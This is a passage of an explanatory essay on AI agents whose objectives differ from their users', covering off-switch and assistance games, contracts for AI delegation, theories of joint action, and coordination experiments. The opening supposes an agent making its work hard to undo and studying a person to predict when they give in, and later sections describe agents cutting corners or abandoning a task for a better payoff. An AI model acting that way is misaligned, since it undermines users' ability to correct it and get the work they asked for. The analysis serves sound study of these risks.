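The same reasoning applies when the person corrects the agent. If the agent has guessed wrongly and the person stops it, the agent learns that the person prefers the weekend, and complying raises its payoff by 3. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) develops this idea, showing that an AI system unsure of a rational person's preferences can gain by letting that person switch it off.

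If the agent has its own objective, as in the 10/7 game, complying with the stop lowers its payoff from 10 to 7. It would gain by making its early work hard to undo, and by learning about the person mainly to predict when they will give in. More information about the person's preferences solves the coordination problem in an assistance game, but when objectives differ it may just help the agent to lead.

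### Delegation and hidden effort

A user who delegates a task also leads, by setting the terms, but often cannot see how the follower responds. The user may receive a migrated database without knowing which model did the work or how much computing time it used. Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party puts in the effort, and the party that benefits cannot observe it. In Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's account, it is then rational for the party doing the work to cut corners.

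The usual ways of paying for AI give little protection. A provider that charges per token (the small units of text that a language model processes) earns more from a wordy answer, and one that charges a flat subscription saves money by doing less. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a further risk, that the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. The paper's figures for a coding benchmark show the incentive to do so. GPT-5 succeeded on 65% of the tasks and GPT-5 mini on 59.8%, at about an eighth of the cost. Both models date from August 2025.

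Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation that might arise. A contract for the migration might fix the deadline and the number of records but leave out how to handle duplicate customers. People fill such gaps with common sense and shared standards. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, drawing on a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, warn that AI agents do not inherently have either. An agent could therefore satisfy the written terms and still do something the user would have ruled out if asked.

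### Payment by results

If the user can't observe effort, payment can depend on the outcome instead. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract in which the user pays the provider a fixed share α of the output's value. The provider secretly picks a model and a number of tokens. Quality rises with the number of tokens, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling M. The provider does no work unless α exceeds τ = c/(Mk), where c is the cost per token and k measures how fast quality approaches the ceiling. If only one model is available, the best share for the user to offer is √τ.

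An invented example shows what the user loses when the provider's choice of model is hidden. The weaker model has a ceiling of 60 and τ = 0.04, and the stronger one has a ceiling of 90 and τ = 0.1. If the user could insist on the stronger model, the best offer would be a 32% share, and the user would keep 42.1 points of value. At 32%, however, the provider earns more by using the weaker model. It switches to the stronger one only at about 50%, which leaves the user with 35.9. The user does better to offer 20%, accept the weaker model and keep 38.4, so the stronger model goes unused even though both sides know exactly what is going on.

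Checking results also costs money. Saig and colleagues give an example in which good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the user, but the user can only tell whether the work is good through an inspection that costs 1. The user has to pay for both, and so gains nothing from a task that would otherwise produce a surplus of 1.

Saig and colleagues' remedy is to inspect selectively. They used existing answers from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The user first checks, at no cost, whether an answer has at least 250 characters. For $0.30, the user can also find out whether the answer beats one from a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed that a winning answer is worth $2.

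In the best contract found, the user inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that wins and $0.03 for each long answer. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs the user about $0.03 per answer, averaged across all answers. The last column below is calculated from the published probabilities and costs.

| Model | Provider's cost per answer | Average value to user | Provider's margin under the contract |
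|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 cents | $0.17 | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 cents | $0.88 | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 cents | $1.08 | 4.6 cents |

GPT-4o is the provider's most profitable choice, though by less than a tenth of a cent. The user's expected gain is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract, which pays by length alone. Given the published figures, no payment by length could make GPT-4o the provider's best choice, because rewarding long answers favours GPT-4o mini and rewarding short ones favours GPT-3.5 Turbo.

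The 14% is calculated from benchmark data on models that OpenAI has since replaced. No provider responded to the contract, and the $2 value was an order-of-magnitude estimate. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of cases, by 1.5% to 21%. The thin margins in the table also suggest that a small error about the provider's costs could make a cheaper model the more profitable choice.

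### Do AI agents maximise money?

These contracts assume that whoever chooses the effort wants the payment and dislikes the cost. That is reasonable for a company choosing which model to run. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen extend the assumption to the AI agents themselves, and acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with their providers. They argue that an agent may acquire its provider's goals by design or through training, and cite evidence that such agents can understand and respond to economic incentives. But a model that can work out the most profitable action may not want the money, and so may still choose another action.

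Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose performance on complex engineering tasks declined. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and to a new effort setting that defaulted to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as an agent becoming more frugal in a way that raises the provider's profit. But the company made the changes, and the example doesn't show that the model responds to payment. The effect on profit isn't obvious either, because using fewer tokens saves money on a customer with a flat subscription but reduces the revenue from one who pays per token.

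Other research also leaves open whether language models act to maximise money. Sreenivas and Larson found that simple learning algorithms, playing both the user and the provider, settled close to the contracts their theory predicts. They had built the monetary payoff into those algorithms, so the result shows only that a money-maximiser can learn the game. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models (2026)* reviews experiments in which language models choose contracts and costly effort. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to equilibrium. That fits the economic view, but the models also responded to social framing, which would not affect an agent that cared only about money.

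A more direct test would keep the task and its wording fixed, change only the payment and who receives it, and measure the agent's effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say it is unclear how responsive agents are to incentives, and that this depends on their training, although they expect the rational-agent model to become more accurate over time. Until such tests exist, there is better support for using payment by results to influence providers than to influence agents. Paying for a finished migration gives the provider a reason to use a capable model, but an agent whose training favours the batches might keep choosing them whatever the user pays.

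## Whether reaching an equilibrium amounts to joint action

Suppose the agent keeps choosing the batches and the person goes along. The person gets 7, the agent gets 10, and neither would gain by switching alone. Philosophers of joint action ask whether partners in this position are acting together or only side by side.

Whether the pair acted jointly may depend on how they reached the equilibrium. In a silent version of the case, the person notices that the agent has started on the batches and joins in because holding out is worth nothing. In a spoken version, the person objects, the two discuss it, the person agrees to the batches, and the agent replies that it will do its part.

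### Equilibrium between strangers

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, argues that acting together takes more than an equilibrium in which each partner's actions and values are common knowledge. In his example, two friends are walking together down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger happens to be walking alongside. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into one another. The stranger's choices may well be in equilibrium with the friends', but he isn't walking with them. Osborne's two pedestrians, who pass each other by stepping to the right, aren't walking together either.

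*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) gives a case with more conflict, a version of Chicken. Two individuals want the same resource, and each can offer to share it or demand all of it. If both share, each gets 2. If only one demands, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0, and if both demand, they fight and each gets −5. Suppose everyone knows that whoever is in the first position nearly always demands and whoever is in the second nearly always backs down. Each then does what the other expects, and each choice is a best reply to the other. But it would be odd to say that the two intend the result together. The silent version of the database case has the same form, although the person at least gets 7.

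Gold and Sugden argue that any Nash equilibrium between people who act intentionally satisfies the core of several leading definitions of shared intention. That core requires each person's intention to fit true beliefs about what the other intends.

### Plans that fit together

Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the stranger lacks a set of connected intentions. In the database case, each partner would intend that the two of them move the records, partly through the other's intention. This rules out, in Bratman's example, getting a travelling companion to Boston by throwing them into the trunk of a car. Each would also intend that their detailed plans mesh, so that both can succeed, and that they respond to each other as they work. Each would keep the intention only as long as the other did, and both could find out that all these conditions hold. Bratman offers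 the conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary.

The partners may have different reasons for moving the records. The person might want it done before an audit, while the agent's prompt rewards it for finishing the migration. Their disagreement about the weekend and the batches is then a conflict between two detailed plans within a shared intention to move the records. Bratman says one function of a shared intention is to give people a framework for bargaining over such conflicts. So on his account, differing objectives don't rule out joint action, and settling on the option the agent prefers could be one step in it.

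The silent version meets some of the conditions. The detailed plans mesh, and each partner has reason to continue only if the other does, because neither can achieve anything alone. But the payoff table doesn't show whether the partners would respond to each other later. Gold and Sugden note that Bratman's earlier work required that a partner would, in at least some circumstances, help if a new problem arose. That work also distinguished "pre-packaged cooperation", in which the roles are fixed beforehand and the partners carry them out without further interaction. A single simultaneous choice is at most pre-packaged cooperation, whereas a month of batches gives both partners many chances to help or fail to help. Gold and Sugden object that Bratman illustrates this responsiveness with singers adjusting to each other in a duet, but doesn't analyse it.

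Bratman, who is writing about people, allows that intentions about another's intentions can be tacit and consist of dispositions to track and support what the partner does, and that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. An agent that keeps a partial plan, fills it in as it goes, avoids steps that would block the person's part and helps when the person is stuck does much of what his theory describes, whether or not it has any experiences. The openness condition could be harder to meet, because the person can't tell from a log of finished batches whether the agent would help.

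### Standing to complain

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) starts from what people acting together may say to each other when one of them stops. José and Marta are walking to the bank together, and José stops halfway. Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping. If José wants to go home, he would be at fault for leaving without her agreement.

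Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Two people have one when each has openly expressed readiness to pursue a goal with the other "as a body", which roughly means that together they should act as a single person with that goal would. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to do their part.

If the agent drops the batches halfway in the silent version of the database case, the person suffers a loss but has no complaint of Gilbert's kind, because nobody has expressed anything. In the spoken version the person does have such a complaint, provided that the agent can make such a commitment at all.

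Gilbert tolerates more conflict than Bratman does. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway, and José may plan to complain about his knee, each hoping to end the trip. Gilbert still counts reaching the bank as their collective goal. On Bratman's account they have no shared intention, because neither intends that they get there. A mere difference between 10 and 7 therefore doesn't rule out a collective goal on Gilbert's account.

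Gilbert's demands on the agent are harder to assess. A language model can produce the words "I'll do my part", but they express readiness only if the model has some readiness to express. A rebuke to a program may be only feedback. Users also stop software whenever they like, without asking for its agreement. Gilbert can accommodate this, since she allows background understandings, as when two acquaintances walk together only as long as it suits them both. A person and an agent could have an understanding that only the person may quit at will.

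Bratman agrees that obligations are common among people who act together, but denies that they are essential. He imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing together after each has said that neither is obliged to continue. If one stops, the other may be surprised, but was not entitled to have the singing continue. His position has a practical attraction for AI partners, because a person can rely on an agent, and be let down by it, without first deciding what software can owe anybody.

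### Asking "What should we do?"

Gold and Sugden look instead at the reasoning that produces an intention. An individual reasoner asks "What should I do?", given what the other will probably do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out the best combination of actions and does their own part of it. Either kind of reasoning can produce the same behaviour. In the silent version, the person considers only their own payoff, so by this test their intention is individual.

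Team reasoning works best where the partners have one objective. If the weekend is worth 10 to each partner and the batches 7, both choosing the batches is still an equilibrium. But a team reasoner sees that both choosing the weekend is best for the two of them and so chooses it, as nearly all experimental subjects do in such games.

In Gold and Sugden's account, it must be common knowledge that each member identifies with the group, that each wants some group payoff U to be as high as possible, and that one combination of actions uniquely maximises U. Each member can then conclude that they should do their part in that combination. In the 10/7 game, the last premise fails under any U that treats the partners alike, as the first three rows below show.

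| How the group ranks outcomes | Both choose the weekend | Both choose the batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 17 | 17 |
| Smaller of the two payoffs | 7 | 7 |
| Product of payoffs | 70 | 70 |
| Sum, counting the person twice | 27 | 24 |
| Sum, counting the agent twice | 24 | 27 |

Gold and Sugden do not say what a team should do when no combination is uniquely best. If both plans were worth 10 to both partners, they could settle the tie by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet, and neither would mind. In the 10/7 game, every such rule favours one partner, so the partners would disagree about which rule to use. The unequal weights in the last two rows break the tie only by counting one partner's payoff for more, and the partners disagree about whose should count for more.

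A team that values equal shares could choose a coin flip or turn-taking, but the partners have to agree on that standard, and learning agents with different ideas of fairness may not. If the partners can't use either method and each can only choose at random, team reasoning still helps slightly. It recommends that each insist half the time, which gives each partner 4.25 instead of the 4.12 they would get in the mixed equilibrium.

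The theory also has to explain why anyone would think as "we". In Gold and Sugden's account, Michael Bacharach thought this depended on how people frame a game, and was more likely when some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another available outcome. The 10/7 game qualifies on that rough description, because both matched outcomes are better for both partners than the mixed equilibrium. The partners might well ask what they should do together and find two answers.

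Bacharach's reasoner also has a rough estimate of how likely the other player is to frame the game the same way. A person has little basis for that estimate when the partner is an unfamiliar AI agent. Sugden's version of team reasoning has a similar difficulty. His team reasoners make a conditional commitment, like a state ratifying a treaty that takes effect only once enough others have ratified it. They act on the commitment when they have reason to believe the others have made it too, for example after long experience of how people in a population behave. People have no such experience of a newly released AI agent.

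Team reasoning might nevertheless be the easiest of these accounts for an AI system to satisfy. Gold and Sugden treat an agent as whatever uses the relevant form of reasoning, and make no metaphysical claims about groups. A planning program that computes the best joint plan and carries out its share literally follows their steps. It is less clear whether a language model does, since a written "we should" may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

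### Less demanding accounts and unequal partners

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has proposed a kind of joint action that even young children could engage in. The partners' actions aim at a single goal, and each partner expects the other's actions to aim at it and the goal to result from what both do. Blomberg, in *Shared Goals and Development*, uses a counterexample to show that this pattern doesn't equip partners to choose means suited to acting together rather than alone, and proposes an undemanding repair. Without this repair, two partners with the same goal in the database case might each plan to copy every record. The psychologist Cordula Vesper and her co-authors propose a similarly sparse design, in which each agent represents its own task and the joint goal, monitors and predicts how the work is going, and adjusts its behaviour to make coordination easier.

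Such accounts allow partners to have different objectives as long as they share a goal. If the payoffs of 10 and 7 are both for a completed migration, the partners share that goal. If the agent instead scores points for batches processed, whether or not the records are usable, the partners don't share a goal, although the agent's work could look the same until a batch fails.

These conditions suit software better than Gilbert's do, but the partners remain unequal. The philosopher Anna Strasser has developed the idea of asymmetric joint action. Her *From tools to social agents* argues that different partners may realise social abilities in different ways, and sets minimal conditions of agency and coordination for an artificial partner. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, place some interactions with AI systems between tool use and proper social interaction. Strasser and Wilby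 (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, also ascribe minimal agency to some artificial systems. A preprint of their paper warns against describing machines as full intentional agents, because people may then wrongly treat them as full moral agents.

On this approach, both versions of the database case could count as asymmetric joint action if the agent tracks the goal and adjusts to the person, but the agent wouldn't necessarily owe the person anything. That fits Butterfill's (2025) thesis that rival accounts of shared intention each capture phenomena the others miss. An account suited to explaining how one partner adjusts their work to the other's may be the wrong one for deciding who has grounds to complain.

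### Whether the difference matters in practice

Someone who thinks mutual best response is enough can accept all these distinctions and point out that the records get moved either way. A user can check payoffs and behaviour more easily than an agent's intentions.

The usual reply is that cooperation without a shared aim ends when the payoffs shift. Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (2022), a reply to Bratman, extends this objection to his more demanding account. She imagines a buyer choosing between two firms that manufacture human-like creatures to carry tables and play quartets. The creatures built to Bratman's design have ordinary intentions, so one can change its mind and leave if something else attracts it. The buyer prefers those built to Gilbert's design, which understand that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency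 on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, agrees that either party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind at will, but thinks the two theories require much the same of partners while the arrangement lasts.

Suppose that halfway through the batches the agent is offered another job worth 11, and that the person gets nothing if it leaves. An agent that maximises its own payoff leaves, because 11 is more than 10. A team reasoner maximising the total stays, because 17 is more than 11. Under a joint commitment, the agent should get the person's agreement before leaving. Bratman's theory protects the person less, because a rational planner resists reconsidering a plan only without new information, and the offer is new information.

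A defender of equilibrium can first answer that a shift in payoffs ends cooperation only if it changes somebody's best reply. With the batches under way, the person stays as long as their solo payoff is below 7, and the agent stays as long as its own is below 10. If both solo payoffs are 6, the person's has to rise by more than 1 before they leave and the agent's by more than 4, so the person, who gave way, is more likely to leave.

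The other answer is that the payoffs can include whatever keeps a committed partner in place. If a rebuke would lower the agent's payoff from leaving by 2, the new job is worth only 9 and the agent stays. Gilbert would object that a commitment is a reason to continue whatever the partner's inclinations, and not just a penalty for leaving. But that reason protects the person only if it affects what the agent does.

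The equilibrium view is weaker when something happens that the payoff table doesn't cover, such as the discovery of duplicate customers that the contract didn't mention. A partner that aims at a usable database has a basis for handling them, while one that responds only to the listed payoffs has none until someone adds the case. Mutual best response may be all a user needs for a short, well-specified task. A month-long migration leaves more room for surprises, and there it matters whether the agent supports the joint goal beyond the rewards listed for it. Users and developers can examine this without settling whether the agent has intentions. They can change its payoffs partway through a task and record whether it leaves, gives warning or asks first.

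## Experiments with people only: what a conflict of interest does to coordination

An AI partner can make coordination difficult for reasons unrelated to its objective, since it may be unfamiliar or have odd habits from its training. Experiments with only people remove these factors. The experimenter pays both players, gives them the same instructions and changes only whether they prefer the same outcome. If players make matching choices less often when their preferences differ, the conflict is the likely cause. The results give a baseline for judging how well a person and an AI coordinate.

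### A difference of ten cents

People who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing a label that stands out, called a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) examined how well this works when players prefer different outcomes. In one game without a conflict of interest, paired participants chose between Chicago's Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if they both chose the same building and nothing otherwise. Of 60 participants, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two drawn at random would match 82% of the time.

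In a second version, matching on the Sears Tower paid one player $100 and the other $101, and matching on the AT&T Building paid the reverse. Only 60% of 99 participants now chose the Sears Tower. If both roles chose it at that rate, random pairs would match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

Those dollars were imaginary, as the instructions in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix show. Two other games paid real money. In one, each player circled X or Y. In the other, each player ticked one of three slices of a pie, and the bottom slice differed from the others in position and colour. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated both games with 142 students in Germany, paying €0.40 per unit. The table gives player 1's payoff first, and the match rates are for randomly drawn pairs.

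| Payoffs if the players match | Crawford and colleagues | Van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| X: 5, 5. Y: 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| X: 5, 5.1. Y: 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| X: 5, 6. Y: 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| X: 5, 10. Y: 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |
| All three slices: 5, 5 | 89% | 44% |
| Upper slices: 6, 6. Bottom slice: 5, 5 | 35% | 43% |
| Upper slices: 5, 6 and 6, 5. Bottom slice: 6, 5 | 31% | 40% |
| Upper slices: 6, 7 and 7, 6. Bottom slice: 7, 5 | 25% | 37% |

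In Crawford and colleagues' X-Y game, a ten-cent difference in payoffs cut the match rate from 64% to 38%, and larger differences did not lower it further. With two options, a match rate below 50% means that either most players in each role chose their own favourite or most in each role chose their partner's. In the $5 and $6 version, 67% of player 1s and 61% of player 2s chose their own favourite.

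Conflict doesn't explain every low figure in the table. When the two upper slices paid each player 6 and the bottom slice paid each player 5, the players had the same interests, yet the match rate was only 35%. The bottom slice stood out but paid less, and little distinguished the two upper slices from each other.

The gain from insisting on the favourite is also too small to explain the drop in the X-Y game. Player 1 prefers Y, but does better with X if the probability that the partner chooses X is above 50.5% when the favourite pays $5.10, 54.5% when it pays $6 and 66.7% when it pays $10. When payoffs were equal, 76% of players chose X, so anyone who expected partners to keep choosing it that often should have chosen X in all three unequal versions. The unequal payoffs must have changed what players expected of each other, or whether they thought about the label.

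### How the players reasoned

Crawford and colleagues suspect that players use two kinds of reasoning. One is level-k thinking, which Crawford's model of first-time players also uses. A player's level, k, is the number of steps they reason ahead from what a naive partner would do. Here the naive player picks the label that stands out if payoffs are equal, and their own favourite if payoffs differ, rather than choosing at random. With equal payoffs, players at every level therefore choose X. With unequal payoffs, a level-1 player expects the partner to insist and so yields, while a level-2 player expects the partner to yield and so insists. The pair matches only if one player takes an odd number of steps and the other an even number.

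Some players in this model yield to a choice they only imagine their partner has made. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* compares them to followers in a leader-follower game and describes the resulting coordination as an accidental by-product of how people think.

The other explanation is team reasoning. A team reasoner might adopt the rule "choose the label that stands out", which would work as well when payoffs differ by ten cents as when they are equal. Team reasoning therefore explains why people coordinate when payoffs are equal, but it explains why they fail when payoffs are unequal only if conflict makes people less likely to reason this way.

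Choices alone could not settle the matter, so van Elten and Penczynski had students play in teams of two. Each student sent a teammate a suggested choice and the reasons for it. A computer then picked one teammate's final decision at random, so students who wanted their own choice to prevail had a reason to explain it well. Three research assistants classified the 851 messages.

With equal payoffs in the X-Y game, players assumed that X would attract people in 48 of the 56 messages that might contain strategic reasoning. When the payoffs were 5 and 5.1, they assumed this in only 9 of 92 such messages, and in 70 they assumed that people would go for their own higher payoff. One student said the difference, four cents in euros, was small enough to give up, but expected the other team to think so too, so recommended insisting.

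The messages support level-k thinking where interests conflict and team reasoning where interests align. But they give little support to the shift from "I" to "we" that Gold and Sugden describe. The assistants counted a message as team reasoning if its writer looked for a rule that both sides could follow. Van Elten and Penczynski found only two possible cases in which a writer asked what both sides should do as one group.

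Their equal-payoff pie game also produced far fewer matches than the original, 44% against 89%, so a focal point can fail even when players' interests don't conflict. They had added a symbol to each slice, including a dollar sign, for technical reasons. Few messages mentioned what the dollar sign meant, but it may still have drawn attention away from the bottom slice. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) observed in several games that players coordinated readily on an option of a different kind from the rest, except when some options were prominent.

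### Higher stakes and hidden payoffs

Higher stakes may not help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, had 288 students each play one game once, by putting a slip marked A or B into an envelope. When matching paid both players the same amount, the match rate was 74.6% at £0.50, 71.6% at £5 and 95.8% at £15. When each player's favourite paid a fifth more than the other option, the rate was about 50% at all three levels, including the one that paid £15 and £18. Each unequal version had only 24 players in each role, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the stakes, but not a rise as large as the one with equal payoffs.

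Outside the laboratory, partners often don't know exactly what an outcome is worth to each other, and a conflict of interest may be less obvious to them. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, tested whether hiding payoffs would help players coordinate. Two players saw two discs on a table, and each claimed what they wanted. They earned money only if they did not claim the same disc. In some games one disc lay nearer to each player, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. The players' interests conflicted when both valued the same disc more.

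In one condition, players knew what each disc was worth to them but not what it was worth to the other player. Their own values could not help them coordinate, so the sensible course was to ignore them and follow the rule. Players didn't ignore their values, and they coordinated, if anything, less well than players who knew they were in conflict. When neither player knew any exact values, nearness helped more, but still less than when both knew there was no conflict.

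Some cues can still help, though. Isoni and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with discs, nearness improved coordination even when interests conflicted, and that players have also used each other's gender as a cue. These cues may help because they connect a particular player with a particular outcome, whereas the letter X gives neither player a special claim. A stronger label may also help. According to the literature review in *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), Rojo Arjona and colleagues (2022) added ordinary slices to the pie so that the unusual one stood out more, and this counteracted some of the harm from conflict.

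An equal compromise can also be a focal point. Isoni and colleagues describe two games by Faillo and co-authors in which one option paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another paid the reverse. When a third option paid 9 to each player, 69% chose it, although either of the others would have paid one player more and the other no less. When the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6% chose it. So a compromise like the film that Guarnieri and Luzzati offer their couple may attract people mainly because it favours neither of them.

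### Messages before the choice

Players can also settle who yields by talking. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross let players send nonbinding messages before choosing. Messages worked best when only one player could send them. When both could, they still reached an equilibrium more often than players without messages, and several rounds helped more than one, but the conflict between them remained.

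A one-way message gives the sender much the same advantage as a binding commitment gives a leader, if the receiver believes it. The message doesn't need a penalty to enforce it, because once the receiver goes along with it, the sender gains nothing by switching to a different choice.

When both partners can send messages, the original problem returns, because each can announce its own favourite. Suppose that partners in the 10/7 game follow their announcements if these agree, so that the partner whose favourite was announced gets 10 and the other gets 7. If the announcements differ, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 4.12 to each. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game with messages, each partner announces its own favourite 67% of the time, and the pair matches 71% of the time. That is better than the 48% they would manage without messages, but well below what a single believed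 message achieves.

Isoni and colleagues cite experiments in which players coordinated by using the fact that one of them was described as moving first, although the game was strategically the same as one with simultaneous moves.

### Compromise and turn-taking

*Compromise or Alternation?*, a laboratory study in the journal *Behavioral Sciences*, had participants play in pairs, each choosing A, B or C. If both chose A, player 1 got the larger payoff and player 2 the smaller, and if both chose B, the payoffs were reversed. If both chose C, each got 100 tokens, and if their choices differed, neither got anything. The larger and smaller payoffs were 250 and 50 tokens in one version, 220 and 80 in another, and 180 and 120 in the third. After a practice phase, each participant played three phases of 20 rounds, each with a new partner.

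Taking turns gives each player an average of 150 tokens a round in every version, so it always pays more than the compromise. Even a pair that failed to match for six rounds and then alternated for the other 14 would earn 2,100 tokens each, compared with 2,000 each for a pair that chose C from the start. But one player has to yield first, and in the most unequal version that means accepting 50 tokens instead of 100 with no guarantee that the partner will yield in turn.

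Turn-taking was the most common strategy in all three versions. The most unequal payoffs led to the lowest match rate and led more pairs to compromise, while pairs with payoffs of 180 and 120 were the least likely to compromise. This fits the payoffs, since a player who yields in the 180/120 version gets 120, which is more than the compromise gives, but only 80 or 50 in the other two.

Repetition reduced the harm that unequal payoffs did at first. Pairs started taking turns sooner with each phase, and they improved more when the payoffs were more unequal. Two players who had both taken turns with earlier partners were also more likely to do so with each other. Average earnings were still lower where payoffs were more unequal, even though a match on A or B was worth 300 tokens to the pair in every version.

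*Compromise or Alternation?* describes an earlier experiment by He and Wu (2020) in which adding a compromise, an equal but less valuable option, improved coordination between players who met once. Among players who met repeatedly, however, it delayed turn-taking and reduced their total payoff.

### When fairness is expensive

Turn-taking in these games is equal and efficient because the two unequal outcomes have the same total. Romero and Zhang studied games in which the totals differ. In the game where one player's favourite outcome is worth 20 and the other's is worth 10, equalising the players' earnings lowers the pair's total from 20 to 13.3 a round. With strict alternation, the pair earns 15 a round, but the first player gets twice as much as the second.

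Romero and Zhang call the clash between equality and efficiency a normative conflict. Their participants played a series of repeated games in which the inequality of the payoffs changed gradually, so that a habit formed in one game could influence the next. For example, players might start by strictly alternating when that is both equal and efficient, and continue once it is neither. Normative conflict made it difficult for participants to coordinate. Repetition therefore helps most when the players can agree on what a fair division would be.

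### From two people to a person and an AI

Some of these findings should apply whether the partner is a person or an AI. A person choosing between X and Y needs to estimate what the partner will do, and a small conflict of interest can disrupt that estimate even when little money is at stake. A company may not avoid the problem by concealing its agent's objective, since Isoni and colleagues' players coordinated no better when they couldn't see each other's payoffs.

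The match rates in these experiments are a poor forecast of how often a person and an AI agent would coordinate. Most of the experiments paired anonymous students who had no obvious reason to treat one player's preference as more important. A person and an agent differ visibly, and the rule "the user decides" might help them coordinate, as nearness did with the discs. Equality may be a weaker focal point for them than for two players paid in money, since their payoffs may have no common unit. Turn-taking also depends on experience, and an agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot draw on its experience with earlier partners.

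Students also differ from one another more than copies of a single AI model might. Suppose that people facing an agent chose as Crawford and colleagues' player 1s did in the $5 and $6 game, where 67% insisted on their favourite. They would match an agent that always yielded 67% of the time and one that always insisted 33% of the time, compared with 46% for the human partners in that experiment. The agent's disposition would then matter more than the size of the conflict. With practice, people could learn to insist when the agent always yields and yield when it always insists, and either pair could match every time. The calculation assumes that people start out treating a machine as they would another student, and that the machine doesn't adapt to their behaviour.

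## Experiments with people and continuously adapting machines

Many machines adapt to the person using them. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, can change how hard it pushes while its wearer changes how they walk. Each partner has a range of settings, rather than a choice between two plans, and keeps adjusting them as the other adjusts. Something similar would happen in the database case if the agent kept changing the batch size while the person kept changing how many records to check by hand.

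A group at the University of Washington has run several experiments of this kind. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) gave a person and a machine different objectives and tested three ways for the machine to adapt. The machines were short programs with explicit cost formulas, so their objectives were known exactly. The group collected the data in 2020, and the results described below come from their preprint. Chasnov and colleagues (2025) later published the work in *Scientific Reports*.

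### The game and its possible outcomes

Each participant saw a bar on a screen and moved a mouse or finger from side to side to keep it as short as possible. The position h ran from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. The height of the bar reflected the person's cost, which also depended on a number m that the machine set and the person never saw:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125.

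The machine could observe h, and set m to lower a different cost:

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm.

The person does best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine does best when both are 0. Each controls only one number, so neither can reach its optimum alone. Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that the main candidate outcomes lie at different points. The costs in this table are calculated from the formulas, and lower is better.

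| Outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with a fixed m | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Person leads with a fixed h | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1, 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

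For a fixed m, the person's best position is h = m/3 − 2/15, and for a fixed h, the machine's best reply is m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, so that is the Nash equilibrium. Both costs would be lower at h = m = 0.

A person who leads takes the copying into account and chooses 0.2. The second row shows what would happen if the machine could lead only by fixing m in advance. The experiments did not test this case, and the machine would gain little from it.

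Twenty people took part in each of the three main experiments. They came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and earned $2 for a session of 10 to 14 minutes. The program randomly reversed left and right between trials so that nobody could memorise a good position.

### Why the fast partner becomes the follower

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly took a step in the direction that lowered its cost. Here the rule is simple. At each step, m moved a fraction α of the way towards h:

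new m = m + α(h − m).

Each participant completed two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α, presented in random order. At α = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 throughout. At α = 1, it copied the person immediately.

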